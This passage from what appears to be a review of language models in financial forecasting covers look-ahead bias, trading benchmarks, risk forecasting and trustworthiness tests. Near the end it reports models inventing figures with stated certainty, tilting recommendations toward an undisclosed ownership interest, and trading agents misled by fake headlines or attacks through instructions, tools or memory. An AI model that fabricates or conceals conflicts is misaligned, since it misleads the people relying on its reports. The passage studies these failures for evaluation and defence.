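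In the training period, the anonymised headlines did better than the originals in both collections, although look-ahead bias should have favoured the originals. Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a distraction effect, in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its judgement of the news. Only the difference for Thomson Reuters headlines in the training period was clearly larger than chance would explain.

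Pfizer's $160 billion offer for Allergan is one example. GPT-3.5 called the news bad for Allergan's shares when the names were included and good when Allergan's name was hidden. The shares rose 6% in the next trading period, but the deal failed six months later. The model may have drawn on knowledge of that failure, which would have made its short-term forecast worse. A backtest contaminated by later information can therefore understate a model's skill as well as overstate it.

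Glasserman and Lin also blame overconfidence. In the web collection, the average loss was 2.4% when the model misjudged the original headline but stayed neutral on the anonymised one, and 1.0% in the reverse case. But the reverse case was twelve times as common, so it should have cost the anonymised strategy more in total. Overconfidence therefore doesn't explain the anonymised strategy's better returns in that collection.

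The experiment measures only the net effect of look-ahead bias and distraction. If look-ahead bias had added 0.05 points to the daily return and distraction had subtracted 0.08, removing both would have raised the return by 0.03 points, about the difference for Thomson Reuters headlines. Bias of 0.01 and distraction of 0.04 would have given the same result. Newer models remember more and may be distracted less, so results from GPT-3.5 are weak evidence of which effect would be larger today.

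### Testing whether memory improves the forecasts

Gao and colleagues propose a statistical test that doesn't try to remove the memory. It checks whether a model's forecasts are more accurate on the days the model seems to remember. They describe a contaminated forecast as follows:

forecast = true expectation + γ × L × surprise

The true expectation is the forecast that the information available at the time justified. The surprise is the difference between that expectation and what happened. L measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the model has memorised the outcome for this company and date. γ, also between 0 and 1, measures the model's general tendency to use such memories when it forecasts from a text.

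Suppose a headline justified an expected rise of 0.5%, but the share fell by 3.5%. The surprise is −4 percentage points. If L is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, memory shifts the forecast by 0.25 × 0.8 × (−4) = −0.8 points, from +0.5% to −0.3%. The model now predicts the right direction, although the headline justified a rise. If γ were zero, the forecast would stay at +0.5% however well the model remembered the day.

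To estimate L, Gao and colleagues use the question from the Kodak example, which gives only a company and a date and allows the answers "up", "down" and "unknown". The recall score is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down". They then fit this equation to thousands of headlines, with adjustments for each company and date:

next-day return = b₁ × label + b₂ × recall score + b₃ × (label × recall score)

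The label is 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. If b₃ is positive, the label predicts returns better when the model seems to remember the day, which suggests that γ is above zero.

They applied the test to Llama-3.3-70B and 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. A label one step higher, such as good instead of neutral, went with a next-day return that was 0.14 percentage points higher when the recall score was zero and 0.30 points higher when it was one. The average recall score was 0.41, so by a rough calculation, about a third of the label's average predictive power was linked to recall.

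In the second application, the model predicted companies' investment in buildings and equipment from 106,994 earnings calls between 2006 and 2020. The label again predicted investment better when the recall score was high, but the result was only just statistically significant. Gao and colleagues say that raising the score by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread, increases the label's effect by 12%. But the average score was only 0.03, so the estimated bias for this task is small, with recall accounting for less than 3% of the label's average effect.

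### What else could explain the pattern

A high recall score shows that the model is ready to answer, but the answer may be wrong. In the half of the headline sample with the higher scores, a certain "up" went with a return only 0.31 points higher than complete uncertainty did. About half of the daily moves in the whole sample were larger than 1%, so the difference would have been much bigger if the certain answers had always been right. Most of the confident answers were probably not much better than guesses.

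The score may also reflect market turbulence. Its average reached 0.88 in 2020, when prices moved unusually far. In such a year, a correctly labelled headline may be followed by a larger price change even if the model remembers nothing. The adjustment for each date removes the market's average return that day, but not a stronger reaction to news. Repeating the test without 2020, or separately for calm and turbulent periods, would show how much turbulence affects the score.

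Gao and colleagues repeated both tests on data from after the model's training cutoff of December 2023. In the headline test, every recall score fell below 0.0001, which is good evidence that the score depends on training data. The link between the score and the label's accuracy was no longer statistically significant. They take this to confirm that memory caused the earlier result.

But the sample from after the cutoff has only 7,568 headlines, a twelfth as many as the earlier one. When the scores are measured in standard deviations, the estimated link is almost as large after the cutoff (0.058 points) as before it (0.067), so the later result is compatible with either no link or an unchanged one. When scores are this close to zero, the differences between them can't reflect real memorization. An unchanged link would therefore suggest that the score partly tracks something else, such as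 how well known a company is.

The same doubt applies more strongly to the check on investment forecasts. After the cutoff, the tiny remaining difference between the probabilities of "up" and "down" was still a statistically significant predictor of investment. This analysis compared companies within an industry without adjusting for each company's usual level of investment. The model may lean very slightly towards "up" for companies that always invest heavily, which requires no knowledge of the quarter in question.

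The headline labels also predicted returns about twice as strongly in 2024 as in the earlier period (0.44 points per step against 0.21), so the contaminated backtest did not overstate the model's performance in the following year. That year may have been unusually favourable, but the result fits Glasserman and Lin's finding that knowledge of the future doesn't always help.

The test by Gao and colleagues has another limit when forecasts are numbers. If a model repeated actual returns from memory, returns would rise by exactly one point, on average, for each extra point of forecast, as they would for unbiased forecasts made without knowing the outcome. Gao and colleagues exclude this extreme case by assumption, and their test works best for partial leakage.

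The recall question is still worth asking because it takes little compute and needs only the model's output probabilities. A high score on a backtest's dates is a clear warning that the model may remember the outcomes, but it is much less certain how much that memory changed the results.

### Models whose training stops at a date

The cleanest remedy is a model that was never trained on later text. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve small models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each model learned from about 100 billion tokens of web pages crawled by the end of that model's year. The crawl date is a safe cutoff because a page collected in 2015 can't contain text written after 2015.

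Yan, Tang and colleagues then had to teach the models to follow instructions without introducing later knowledge. Ordinary training examples are written by people or recent language models, so they can reflect how events turned out. The team instead had a recent model write questions and answers from each year's own documents, using only words from the source document and a fixed list of connecting words. A program discarded any pair that broke this rule. A recent model also chose the documents, which may have let in a little later knowledge, because the model could favour topics that later became important.

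In the backtest, each headline from 2014 to 2024 received two labels, one from the version whose cutoff was the year before the headline and one from the 2024 version, which had later information. The same comparison was made for PIT-4B and ChronoGPT, date-limited models from other groups. The first pair of columns shows how much the next day's return rose, in hundredths of a percentage point, when the label increased by one standard deviation. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's return above the interest on safe assets, divided by how much the return varies.

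| Model | Return, date-limited | Return, 2024 version | Sharpe ratio, date-limited | Sharpe ratio, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, trained on instructions | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| DatedGPT, base model | 4.9 | 5.9 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| PIT-4B, base model | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, fine-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| ChronoGPT, trained on instructions | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.59 | 1.22 |

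For the two strongest models, later information raised the Sharpe ratio by 14% and 4%, so most of their apparent skill remained without it. If these results carried over to larger models, look-ahead bias would exaggerate a good backtest result but would not fully explain it. But larger models memorize much more, so the exaggeration could be greater.

A Sharpe ratio of 3.20 should itself raise suspicion, since broad share indexes have historically had ratios of roughly 0.5. The date-limited DatedGPT portfolio earned an average of 0.73% a day, or over 180% a year before compounding. A strategy that trades every day would lose much of this to trading costs, which a backtest can ignore even when it is free of look-ahead bias.

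The "lookahead premium" of 26.4 hundredths of a point in the paper's abstract comes from a regression that tests whether the 2024 version's labels add information to those of the date-limited version. It is not the difference between the two versions' results, which is only 4.7 hundredths of a point (33.0 minus 28.3).

A second opinion can add information without any knowledge of the future. Two equally skilled analysts labelling the same headlines would make different mistakes, so using both sets of labels would usually predict returns better than using one. The 2024 version may also be slightly better at language, since it averaged 41.8 on general tests, compared with 39.4 for the 2013 version. Yan, Tang and colleagues think data quality is an unlikely explanation, because PIT-4B's date-limited versions performed about equally well after 2014.

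They could check this with their existing models. The 2018 and 2019 versions could both label headlines from 2020, which neither had seen. If the 2019 version's labels added nearly as much information as the 2024 version's do, most of the premium would not come from look-ahead bias.

Each of the twelve DatedGPT models took about 2,000 hours to train on a single high-end graphics processor, or roughly 24,000 hours in total. A university can afford that, but the models have only 1.3 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as Llama-3.3-70B. A firm can use a DatedGPT backtest to check whether a trading idea worked at all in past years without knowledge of later events, but not to measure the accuracy of a much larger model it plans to trade with.

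### Correcting or filtering an existing model

Fine-tuning a large model to forget later events would be much cheaper than training a new one, but the model may still contain the information after it stops giving the answers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from a model's answers alone whether the information has been removed or only suppressed. The same problem affects any correction judged only by the model's outputs. A developer would have to examine the parameters, and there is no reliable way to confirm that a particular fact is gone.

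A researcher could instead discard the forecasts most likely to depend on memory. One way to identify them is membership inference, which estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) examines the limits of this method for detecting and filtering contaminated financial signals. Testing for the Kodak headline, for example, can miss contamination because the training data could lack the headline but include a hundred later articles about the share price.

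Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, argue that economists can manage leakage by choosing their model and research design carefully. Lopez-Lira and colleagues reply that checking whether a study's texts were in the training data is not enough, because a model can learn the outcome from other sources. A researcher can avoid both kinds of leakage by taking an older model with a documented cutoff and testing it only on later news, but that model may be weaker than those now in use.

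Filtering by the recall score addresses the problem more directly, because the score tests recall of the outcome. In the headline data, about 42% of the company-days had a score near zero, so a strict filter would discard more than half the sample. It would remove most of 2020 and probably many large companies, leaving a test on quieter days and less familiar shares. Good results on that remainder might not apply to the companies a firm trades.

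Even then, a model with a low score may remember some outcomes. When asked directly for Nvidia's month-end prices before the cutoff, GPT-4o was off by 24% on average, compared with 9% when the question included the previous two months' prices. Having a recent price to start from explains part of that improvement, but the model also got the direction right more often (81% against 77%). A headline or an earnings call could similarly help the model recall an outcome that it wouldn't recall from a bare question.

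Researchers can avoid all of these difficulties by asking models about events that have not happened yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this for economic indicators by collecting the models' estimates before the official figures appear. This approach is slow because a researcher who asks for one monthly figure gets only twelve results a year.

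## Accuracy on data the model has not seen

Like memory, the researchers' choice of stocks and months can make a model look better in a backtest than it is. A program with no skill can look good on a few popular shares in a good half-year. Testing more companies over more years reduces this problem, and testing on prices that nobody knows yet also rules out memory.

### More stocks and more years

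Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, reviewed how earlier trading agents had been tested. TradingAgents was tested on three shares over three months, and FinMem on five shares over six months. The researchers then reran FinMem on four of those five shares for the original period, October 2022 to April 2023.

| Share | Buy and hold | FinMem, as published | FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o-mini | FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o |
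|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20% | +62% | +20% | +5% |
| Netflix | +43% | +36% | +33% | +16% |
| Amazon | −13% | +5% | +3% | −20% |
| Microsoft | +21% | +23% | −7% | +13% |

FinMem still made money trading Tesla shares while they fell by a fifth. But most of the gains were well below the published ones, and the smaller model did better than GPT-4o on three of the four stocks, which suggests that luck played a large part.

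Li and colleagues also report that FinMem's return on Microsoft changed from +23% to −22% when the test ran two months longer. The second figure comes from another team's run, which weakens the comparison. To go from the first return to the second, FinMem would have had to lose 37% in the extra two months, when Microsoft's shares rose by about 9%. Even a constant bet against Microsoft would have lost far less, so most of the change probably comes from differences between the two runs.

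A longer test needs a fair list of companies. Suppose a researcher tests a strategy from 2004 onwards on today's S&P 500 companies. None of them went bankrupt in the meantime, and many joined the index because their shares had already risen, so even random purchases from this list would do well. This distortion is called survivorship bias.

FINSABER, Li and colleagues' testing framework, avoids this problem by using the index's membership at the start of each test year, including companies that later left the stock market. For each year from 2004 to 2024, it picks a few shares by a fixed rule, for example at random or by their recent price rise. Each trading method then decides daily whether to buy, sell or hold each share. The next table gives the average annual return and the Sharpe ratio. ARIMA is a decades-old statistical method that forecasts a series from its own recent values.

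| Method | Random shares: return / Sharpe ratio | Recent risers: return / Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% / 0.32 | 9.9% / 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% / 0.26 | 13.3% / 0.54 |
| FinMem | −0.1% / −0.25 | 3.6% / 0.03 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% / 0.09 | 14.0% / 0.10 |

FinAgent, the other language-model agent in the test, had the highest return on recent risers, but its low Sharpe ratio means that it took much more risk for this return than ARIMA did. After adjusting for general market movements, its return was 6.6 percentage points a year higher than expected, but a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 35% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent has no real skill, but the result is too uncertain to establish whether it has any.

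FINSABER also deducts a broker's commission of $0.0049 per share, with a minimum of $0.99 per order. The minimum is 0.1% of a $1,000 order, so buying and later selling costs 0.2%. Real trading costs also include the spread, which is the gap between the price a buyer pays and the lower price a seller gets. A large order can also move the price against the trader. These costs matter most to agents that trade often. FinMem's commission ratio was five to nine times FinAgent's.

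The language models' training data may have included parts of the test period. Li and colleagues argue that this could only have helped the models, which would make the poor results stronger evidence against them. That is plausible but not certain, since Glasserman and Lin found that knowledge of a company can also make a forecast worse.

### Ten months of live recommendations

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), by two researchers at Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, reports the most detailed live test. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score all 35 companies in the Ibex 35, Spain's main share index, at the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026. The models could search the web for current data. A simulated portfolio bought the five shares with the highest scores, sold short the five with the lowest,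 and held these positions for the month.

They compared three ways of prompting the model. The simple question let the model choose its own method. The structured prompt gave it a formula with fixed weights, such as 20% for valuation and 15% for financial health. In the third version, which they call chain-of-thought reasoning, a person reviewed the scores from the structured prompt and had the model correct its mistakes.

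The first figure in each cell is the average monthly return above the index. The second is the proportion of forecasts that were right about whether a stock would do better or worse than the index.

| Platform | Simple question | Structured prompt | Structured prompt with human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.7% / 56.9% | 1.5% / 56.9% | 3.0% / 54.3% |
| DeepSeek | 0.7% / 54.9% | 2.4% / 56.9% | 2.7% / 54.9% |
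| Gemini | 0.9% / 54.6% | 2.8% / 57.1% | 3.0% / 58.6% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% / 55.1% | 2.3% / 60.9% | 3.5% / 60.6% |

These are among the best live results for language models on shares, and the models can't have produced them from memory. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call the returns with human review statistically significant for all four platforms, but they used cut-offs suited to larger samples. With ten monthly results, the average return must be at least about 2.3 times its standard error to pass an ordinary 5% test. Gemini (3.1) and Perplexity (3.0) pass, but ChatGPT (2.0) and DeepSeek (1.7) do not.

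It is less clear that the language models produced these returns. The structured prompt contains the researchers' own investment formula, which favours shares that are cheap relative to earnings and have recently risen. Spanish bank shares often fitted that description in 2025 and had an exceptionally good year. Applying the same formula to the same companies in a spreadsheet might have earned as much. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which presents a trading test on Chinese shares, recommends separating an agent's return into the parts due to the market, to a general investment style and to its choice of individual shares. The Spanish results need this kind of analysis.

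The benefit of human review is also uncertain. Review raised the average monthly return from 2.2% to 3.0%, but average accuracy fell slightly, from 57.9% to 57.1%. Reviews could also continue after the first trading day of the month. The rules allowed only earlier information, but a reviewer who had seen prices move could have been influenced unintentionally.

The reported returns include dividends and price changes but not trading costs. If the purchases and the short sales each equal the value of the account, replacing every position means trading four times that value. At a cost of 0.1% of the amount traded, doing this every month would cost 0.4% of the account's value a month. That would eliminate the average gain from the simple question but not the gain from the structured prompt.

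Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk then averaged the scores with new ones based on companies' official filings, which contain more reliable facts than most web pages. The comparison leaves out Gemini because its free version couldn't accept attachments when the test began. For the simple question, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 57.9% and the monthly return from 0.35% to about 1%. Average returns fell with the structured prompt and with human review, mainly because DeepSeek often failed to process long documents.

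### Two trading tests from 2025

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on prices from 3 March to 30 June 2025, a period chosen to fall after the models' training data ended. Each model started with $100,000 in cash and traded shares in 20 large companies from the Dow Jones index for 82 days. The benchmark was an equal investment in all 20 shares on the first day. The results average three runs per model.

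The benchmark returned 0.4%. Eight of the 13 models did better, with returns of 1.1% to 2.5%, and five did worse, including GPT-5 at 0.3%. The paper's table supports its results section, which reports that most models beat the benchmark, rather than its abstract, which reports that most struggled to do so.

All the models' portfolios also fell less from peak to trough than the benchmark, which dropped by 15.2%. A smaller fall doesn't require forecasting skill. The models began with cash, and anyone who invested gradually in a falling market would have lost less and bought some shares at lower prices. A benchmark that invested the money in equal instalments over several weeks would be a fairer comparison.

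Chen and colleagues repeated the test with different numbers of shares for two models, Kimi-K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

| Shares available | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4.6% | −5.7% |
| 10 | +3.2% | +2.5% |
| 20 | +1.9% | −0.4% |
| 30 | −0.5% | −0.9% |

The choice of shares changed each model's return by about eight points, while the two models never differed by more than 2.3 points on the same shares. A ranking based on one list of shares is therefore weak evidence of which model is better. The results table omits the number of trades, and the description of how the simulation fills orders does not include commissions. With 20 shares and 82 days, each run involved up to 1,640 decisions to buy, sell or hold, so even small trading costs could have removed a lead of one or two points.

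*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models for 50 days on live prices and news. In one test, the models divided their money among 15 US shares and cash; in another, they divided it among ten contracts on the prediction market Polymarket. Models with high scores on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, did not necessarily trade better. Yu and colleagues also report that some models adjusted their holdings sensibly to new information. The formula that updates each account does not deduct trading costs.

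Fifty days is too short to show whether better chatbots make better traders. Suppose an account's return differs from the market's by about 0.5 percentage points on a typical day. After 50 days, chance would typically put the account about 3.5 points (0.5 × √50) ahead of or behind the market. Among 21 independent accounts with no skill, the best would on average finish more than six points ahead.

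Researchers also cannot repeat a live test under the same conditions. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) raises this problem and notes that a model's trades can differ greatly between identical runs. Researchers can still save each day's news and prices and rerun the same models on them, but later models may have memorised the outcome.

### How many forecasts are enough?

Suppose a model predicts the direction of prices correctly 53% of the time, and a researcher wants to distinguish it from a coin toss. In the usual design, a coin would pass the test by luck only 5% of the time (a two-sided 5% test), and the model would pass 80% of the time (80% power). The number of forecasts needed is:

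n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47)) / (0.53 − 0.50)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is about 2,200 independent forecasts, or nearly nine years of daily forecasts for one share.

The Spanish test had 350 forecasts per platform and prompt. Even if they were all independent, a test of that size would detect a true accuracy of 53% only about one time in five. It could reliably detect only an accuracy of about 57.5% or more. A weak result in a short test is therefore poor evidence that a model has no skill.

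Forecasts for the same month are not independent, because shares in the same industry tend to move together. If c is the correlation between whether any two forecasts for the same month are correct, and each month has 35 forecasts, the 350 forecasts are worth about:

350 / (1 + 34 × c)

With a correlation of just 0.1, the 350 forecasts are worth about 80 independent ones. Perplexity's 60.9% accuracy would be very unlikely to arise by chance with 350 independent forecasts, but unremarkable with 80. Testing more months helps more than testing more shares.

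Fifty per cent may also be the wrong standard. A few large companies can raise an index while most of its members do worse than the index. In such a period, a program that always answers "worse than the index" is right more than half the time. Researchers should report the accuracy of that answer alongside the model's.

A real accuracy of 53% might still be too low to trade on profitably. If a share typically moves by 1% a day, the average gain per trade is (0.53 − 0.47) × 1%, or 0.06%. Costs of 0.05% to buy and 0.05% to sell would turn this into a loss of 0.04%. With monthly forecasts and a typical move of 5%, the same accuracy would be profitable, with an average gain of 0.3% before costs and 0.2% after them.

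### Forecasting how large a loss could be

Banks also need forecasts of how much they could lose. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a given share of days. For example, a portfolio with a one-day value at risk of €30,000 at the 1% level should lose more than €30,000 on about one day in 100. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days, such as the worst 2.5%. Unlike value at risk, it takes into account how large the losses are on those days.

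Banks often estimate both with a GARCH model, a formula that adjusts its estimate of volatility each day:

tomorrow's variance = a + b × (today's return)² + c × today's variance

Variance is the square of volatility, and a, b and c are numbers estimated from past data. A large move in either direction raises the forecast for tomorrow, and the effect fades over the following days.

*In the Beginning was the Word* (Pele, Bolovăneanu and colleagues, 2025) compared such formulas with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on nine share, bond, commodity and cryptocurrency indexes and funds. It used LLMTime, the method from the earlier exchange-rate tests. Each model received 30 to 150 past daily returns and produced 1,024 possible returns for the next day. The 1% value at risk is roughly the tenth-worst of these, and the 2.5% expected shortfall is the average of about the worst 26.

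The next table shows how often the actual loss exceeded the 1% value at risk between late 2021 and March 2024. Rates closer to 1% are better. EWMA is a formula that averages past volatility and gives recent days more weight; this version also adjusts for sudden changes.

| Method and days of past returns | S&P 500 | FTSE 100 | Cryptocurrency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 30 days | 0.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
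| GPT-3.5, 150 days | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4, 30 days | 8.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o, 30 days | 5.4% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Basic GARCH, 250 days | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| EWMA, 120 days | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

With 30 days of returns, GPT-3.5 came close to 1% on seven of the nine assets, so it did at least as well as the formulas by this measure. GPT-4 and GPT-4o badly underestimated the risk. A bank using GPT-4 for the S&P 500 would have exceeded its limit on about one day in 12. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also failed the tests of expected shortfall in almost every case, while GPT-3.5 and most of the formulas passed the main test.

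GPT-3.5's success in the table overstates its forecasting ability. Its forecasts of the next day's return missed by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 for GPT-4. Pele and colleagues attribute its good risk estimates to a bias towards negative returns. In effect, it predicted losses so often that its worst cases happened to be about as bad as the real ones. When it was given longer histories, the bias grew and actual losses almost never exceeded its estimates. A bank relying on those estimates would have set aside more money than it needed.

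Over about 570 trading days for a share index, a perfect method would have about 6 days of excess losses, and anywhere from 2 to 11 would be unsurprising. The test can therefore reject GPT-4 but can't rank GPT-3.5 against the better formulas.

The formulas are also cheaper and faster. Each forecast cost 1 cent with GPT-3.5 and 7 cents with GPT-4, which took more than 20 seconds. A basic GARCH forecast cost almost nothing and took less than half a second. Models trained on numerical series may be more useful. Pele and colleagues cite research in which Google's TimesFM, after fine-tuning, often forecast value at risk better than conventional formulas over more than eight years of US share returns.

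### Errors when nobody attacks

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also recorded errors in the models' reasoning in the Spanish test. They give no error rates, because these depend heavily on the prompt and the model, so their examples show which errors can occur but not how often.

One model combined earnings per share from 2025 with a share price from 2024. If the price had since risen from €10 to €15 and earnings were €1 per share, the model would calculate a price-to-earnings ratio of 10 instead of 15, and the share would look a third cheaper than it was. Another model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German staffing company, to assess Amadeus IT Group, a Spanish travel technology company.

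Models also invented figures. One used a closing price of 18.40 that appeared nowhere in the available data. Checks on incoming news and prices can't catch this kind of error, because the model introduces the false figure itself. In another case, the model reported a weighted score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the correct score was 0.56. Models sometimes acknowledged a mistake when told about it but kept using the wrong value.

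A program outside the model can easily prevent some of these errors by fetching the prices, checking the company's identifier and doing the arithmetic, leaving the model to judge only the text. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk recommend making models show their sources and intermediate calculations, checking these independently, and keeping a person in charge. They found that reasoning errors became less common as the platforms were updated, but all four types still occurred in January 2026.

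Forecasts also changed with the wording of the question. The average monthly return of ChatGPT's portfolio rose from −0.7% with the simple question to 1.5% with the structured prompt, although its accuracy across all 35 shares was 56.9% both times. The portfolio depends on only ten shares a month, so different scores for a few of them can change its return without changing overall accuracy. In *From Knowing to Doing*, an agent recommended buying more of a well-known Chinese company's shares when it could see the ticker symbol, but declined to trade in all 25 test cases when given the same numbers without the symbol.

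Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, can matter as much as wording. When Pele and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 on the cryptocurrency index, losses exceeded GPT-4's 1% value at risk on 4.6% of days, down from 16.4%. More randomness spread out the simulated returns and so raised the estimated risk, though the market had not changed. A bank would have to calibrate this setting on past data, which removes part of the appeal of a method that needs no training.

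Language-model agents also adapt poorly to new market conditions, though there is less evidence for this. In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, FinAgent's average Sharpe ratio was 0.12, compared with 0.61 for buy and hold, because it was too cautious. In years when the index fell by at least 20%, FinAgent averaged −0.38 and buy and hold −0.28. Li and colleagues conclude that language-model agents also take too much risk in falling markets. But by the index's closing levels, 2008 was the only year in the test with a fall that large, and the fall in 2022 was slightly under 20%.

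Risk.net's *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters* (2025) quotes Alexander Denev of the forecasting firm Turnleaf Analytics, who says large models adapt slowly because they learn from so much old data. A smaller model has fewer parameters to adjust when, for example, new US tariffs change how prices behave. Denev says language models made very large errors in his firm's inflation tests. However, the article gives no figures, and his firm sells forecasts from its own simpler models.

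The article also describes a university study in which researchers removed the language model from forecasting systems. The systems forecast just as well without it. This test is useful for any firm that already runs such a system, because comparing the two versions on the same future dates shows whether the language model improves the forecasts.

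## Benchmarks, model validation and supervision

A firm choosing a language model can't rely on public benchmarks to reveal the failures found in the experiments so far, and a US bank can't rely on its supervisors' guidance on testing models either. Benchmarks mostly test a single model on genuine documents. The main US guidance on validating models now excludes generative AI, and therefore most of the systems described here.

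### What FinTrust tests

In *FINTRUST*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) assembled 15,680 test instances to measure how trustworthy language models are in finance. The instances cover seven dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency about conflicts of interest, and the ability to draw new conclusions from company reports. They tested eight general models and three fine-tuned for finance.

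The truthfulness part has two tasks. In the first, the researchers took 1,000 questions about financial documents and removed the numbers needed to answer them. The right response is "None", and the model must also state whether it is certain. The second task has 800 questions that require calculations from long reports, and GPT-4.1 mini compares each answer with the correct one.

The robustness part has 1,320 questions. Some are answerable but contain misspellings, gaps or wording from outside finance, or come with a document full of simulated scanning errors. Others cannot be answered because the document is missing or irrelevant, so a good model should decline to answer. GPT-4.1 mini grades the responses from 1 to 6.

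| Model | Invented an answer when the numbers were missing | Correct calculations | Robustness: answerable / unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 63% | 5.9 / 3.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37% | 64% | 5.8 / 3.9 |
| o4-mini | 21% | 64% | 5.8 / 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 61% | 5.9 / 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18% | 48% | 5.8 / 4.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39% | 59% | 5.6 / 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 58% | 5.8 / 3.1 |
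| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 56% | 5.7 / 4.5 |
| Fin-R1 (fine-tuned) | 29% | 32% | not tested |
| XuanYuan-FinX1 (fine-tuned) | 31% | 58% | not tested |
| DianJin-R1 (fine-tuned) | 25% | 39% | not tested |

Financial fine-tuning brought no visible advantage, as the fine-tuned models invented an answer 28% of the time on average and the general models 26%. When a model invented an answer, it presented it as certain at least 79% of the time, so users could not have relied on its stated confidence to spot the error.

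Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 did badly at calculation, probably because they are small, with about seven billion parameters each. XuanYuan-FinX1, which has 70 billion, did about as well as the general models. Hu and colleagues did not test the models that these three were fine-tuned from, so the results can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of size. They also left all three out of the robustness test because the documents often exceeded the length the models could process, so there are no robustness scores for fine-tuned models.

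### What a question-and-answer benchmark misses

FinTrust's truthfulness task removes information from a document, whereas an attacker adds false information, which calls for different behaviour from the model. Suppose the task used the fabricated article from the earlier experiment and asked how much the Federal Trade Commission had fined Disney. A model that answered "$2.5 billion" would get full marks for reading the document correctly. In the forecasting test, the same reliance on the text led models to cite the invented fine as a reason for their forecasts.

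The benchmark also supplies the document, so its scores contain no information about how often a forecaster's own searches would retrieve a false article.

One FinTrust task, which tests transparency, involves share prices. The model receives tweets and several months of prices for two companies, one whose shares then rose and one whose shares then fell. The instructions also mention an ownership link to one of the two. Models tended to shift towards the company with the link, often without disclosing it. Putting a firm's holdings into a forecaster's instructions may bias its forecasts in the same way.

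The task is a much weaker test of forecasting skill. Fin-R1 chose the rising share most often, but Hu and colleagues suspect that its fine-tuning data overlapped with the test. The prices come from a dataset published in 2022, so the other models may also have memorised the outcomes, which memorisation tests are meant to detect.

### Fifteen trading schemes against a checklist

Reviewers can also check the design of a whole system for missing safeguards, as Wang and Saxena (2026) did for academic trading agents in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* They started with 127 papers, read 40 in full and kept the 15 that described in enough detail to assess a system that makes its own trading decisions.

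The review sorted attacks into three categories. The first covers false or manipulated news and market data. The second covers attacks on the agent through its instructions, tools or memory. In the third, a compromised agent spreads false signals or places harmful trades that affect others. It also rated how each scheme would cope with a market crash, from early warning to recovery.

Two people rated each paper using a codebook that listed specific safeguards and fixed rules for scoring them. A scheme got full credit for protecting against false news only if it recorded where each item came from and compared it with other sources. It could get partial credit for using curated inputs or for combining several analyses, for example by voting.

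| Safeguard | No credit | Partial credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against false news and data | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Against harm by an agent someone has taken over | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Early warning of a crash | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Fast reaction to a shock | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Limits on losses | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Recovery after a crash | 8 | 7 | 0 |

None of the 15 papers described either of the two checks on news. Six schemes earned partial credit for voting, debate or similar procedures, but this is weak evidence of protection. In the experiment on trading agents described earlier, a group of three analysts who debated was misled almost as often as a single agent.

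The ratings cover only what each paper describes, so a running system may have safeguards that its paper omits. Wang and Saxena therefore also examined the seven schemes with published code, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 to search for each safeguard in three separate runs. The ratings from code and paper agreed in 39 of 63 cases. The code usually scored better where they differed, but four releases lacked a component that their paper or documentation described, such as QuantAgent's risk agent. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model.

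A test that checks only answers would also miss problems with speed. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the 15 designs, took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration. If its only protection against a crash is another discussion among its agents, the order to stop may come too late.

To estimate the damage that the missing safeguards could allow, Wang and Saxena put agents into a simulated market. Three recent models each sold their entire position after one fake headline, and did the same after the false press release that in 2000 cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. With 400 such agents, one headline crashed the simulated market in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 runs. A halt that needed no model call, combined with hard loss limits, prevented the crash.

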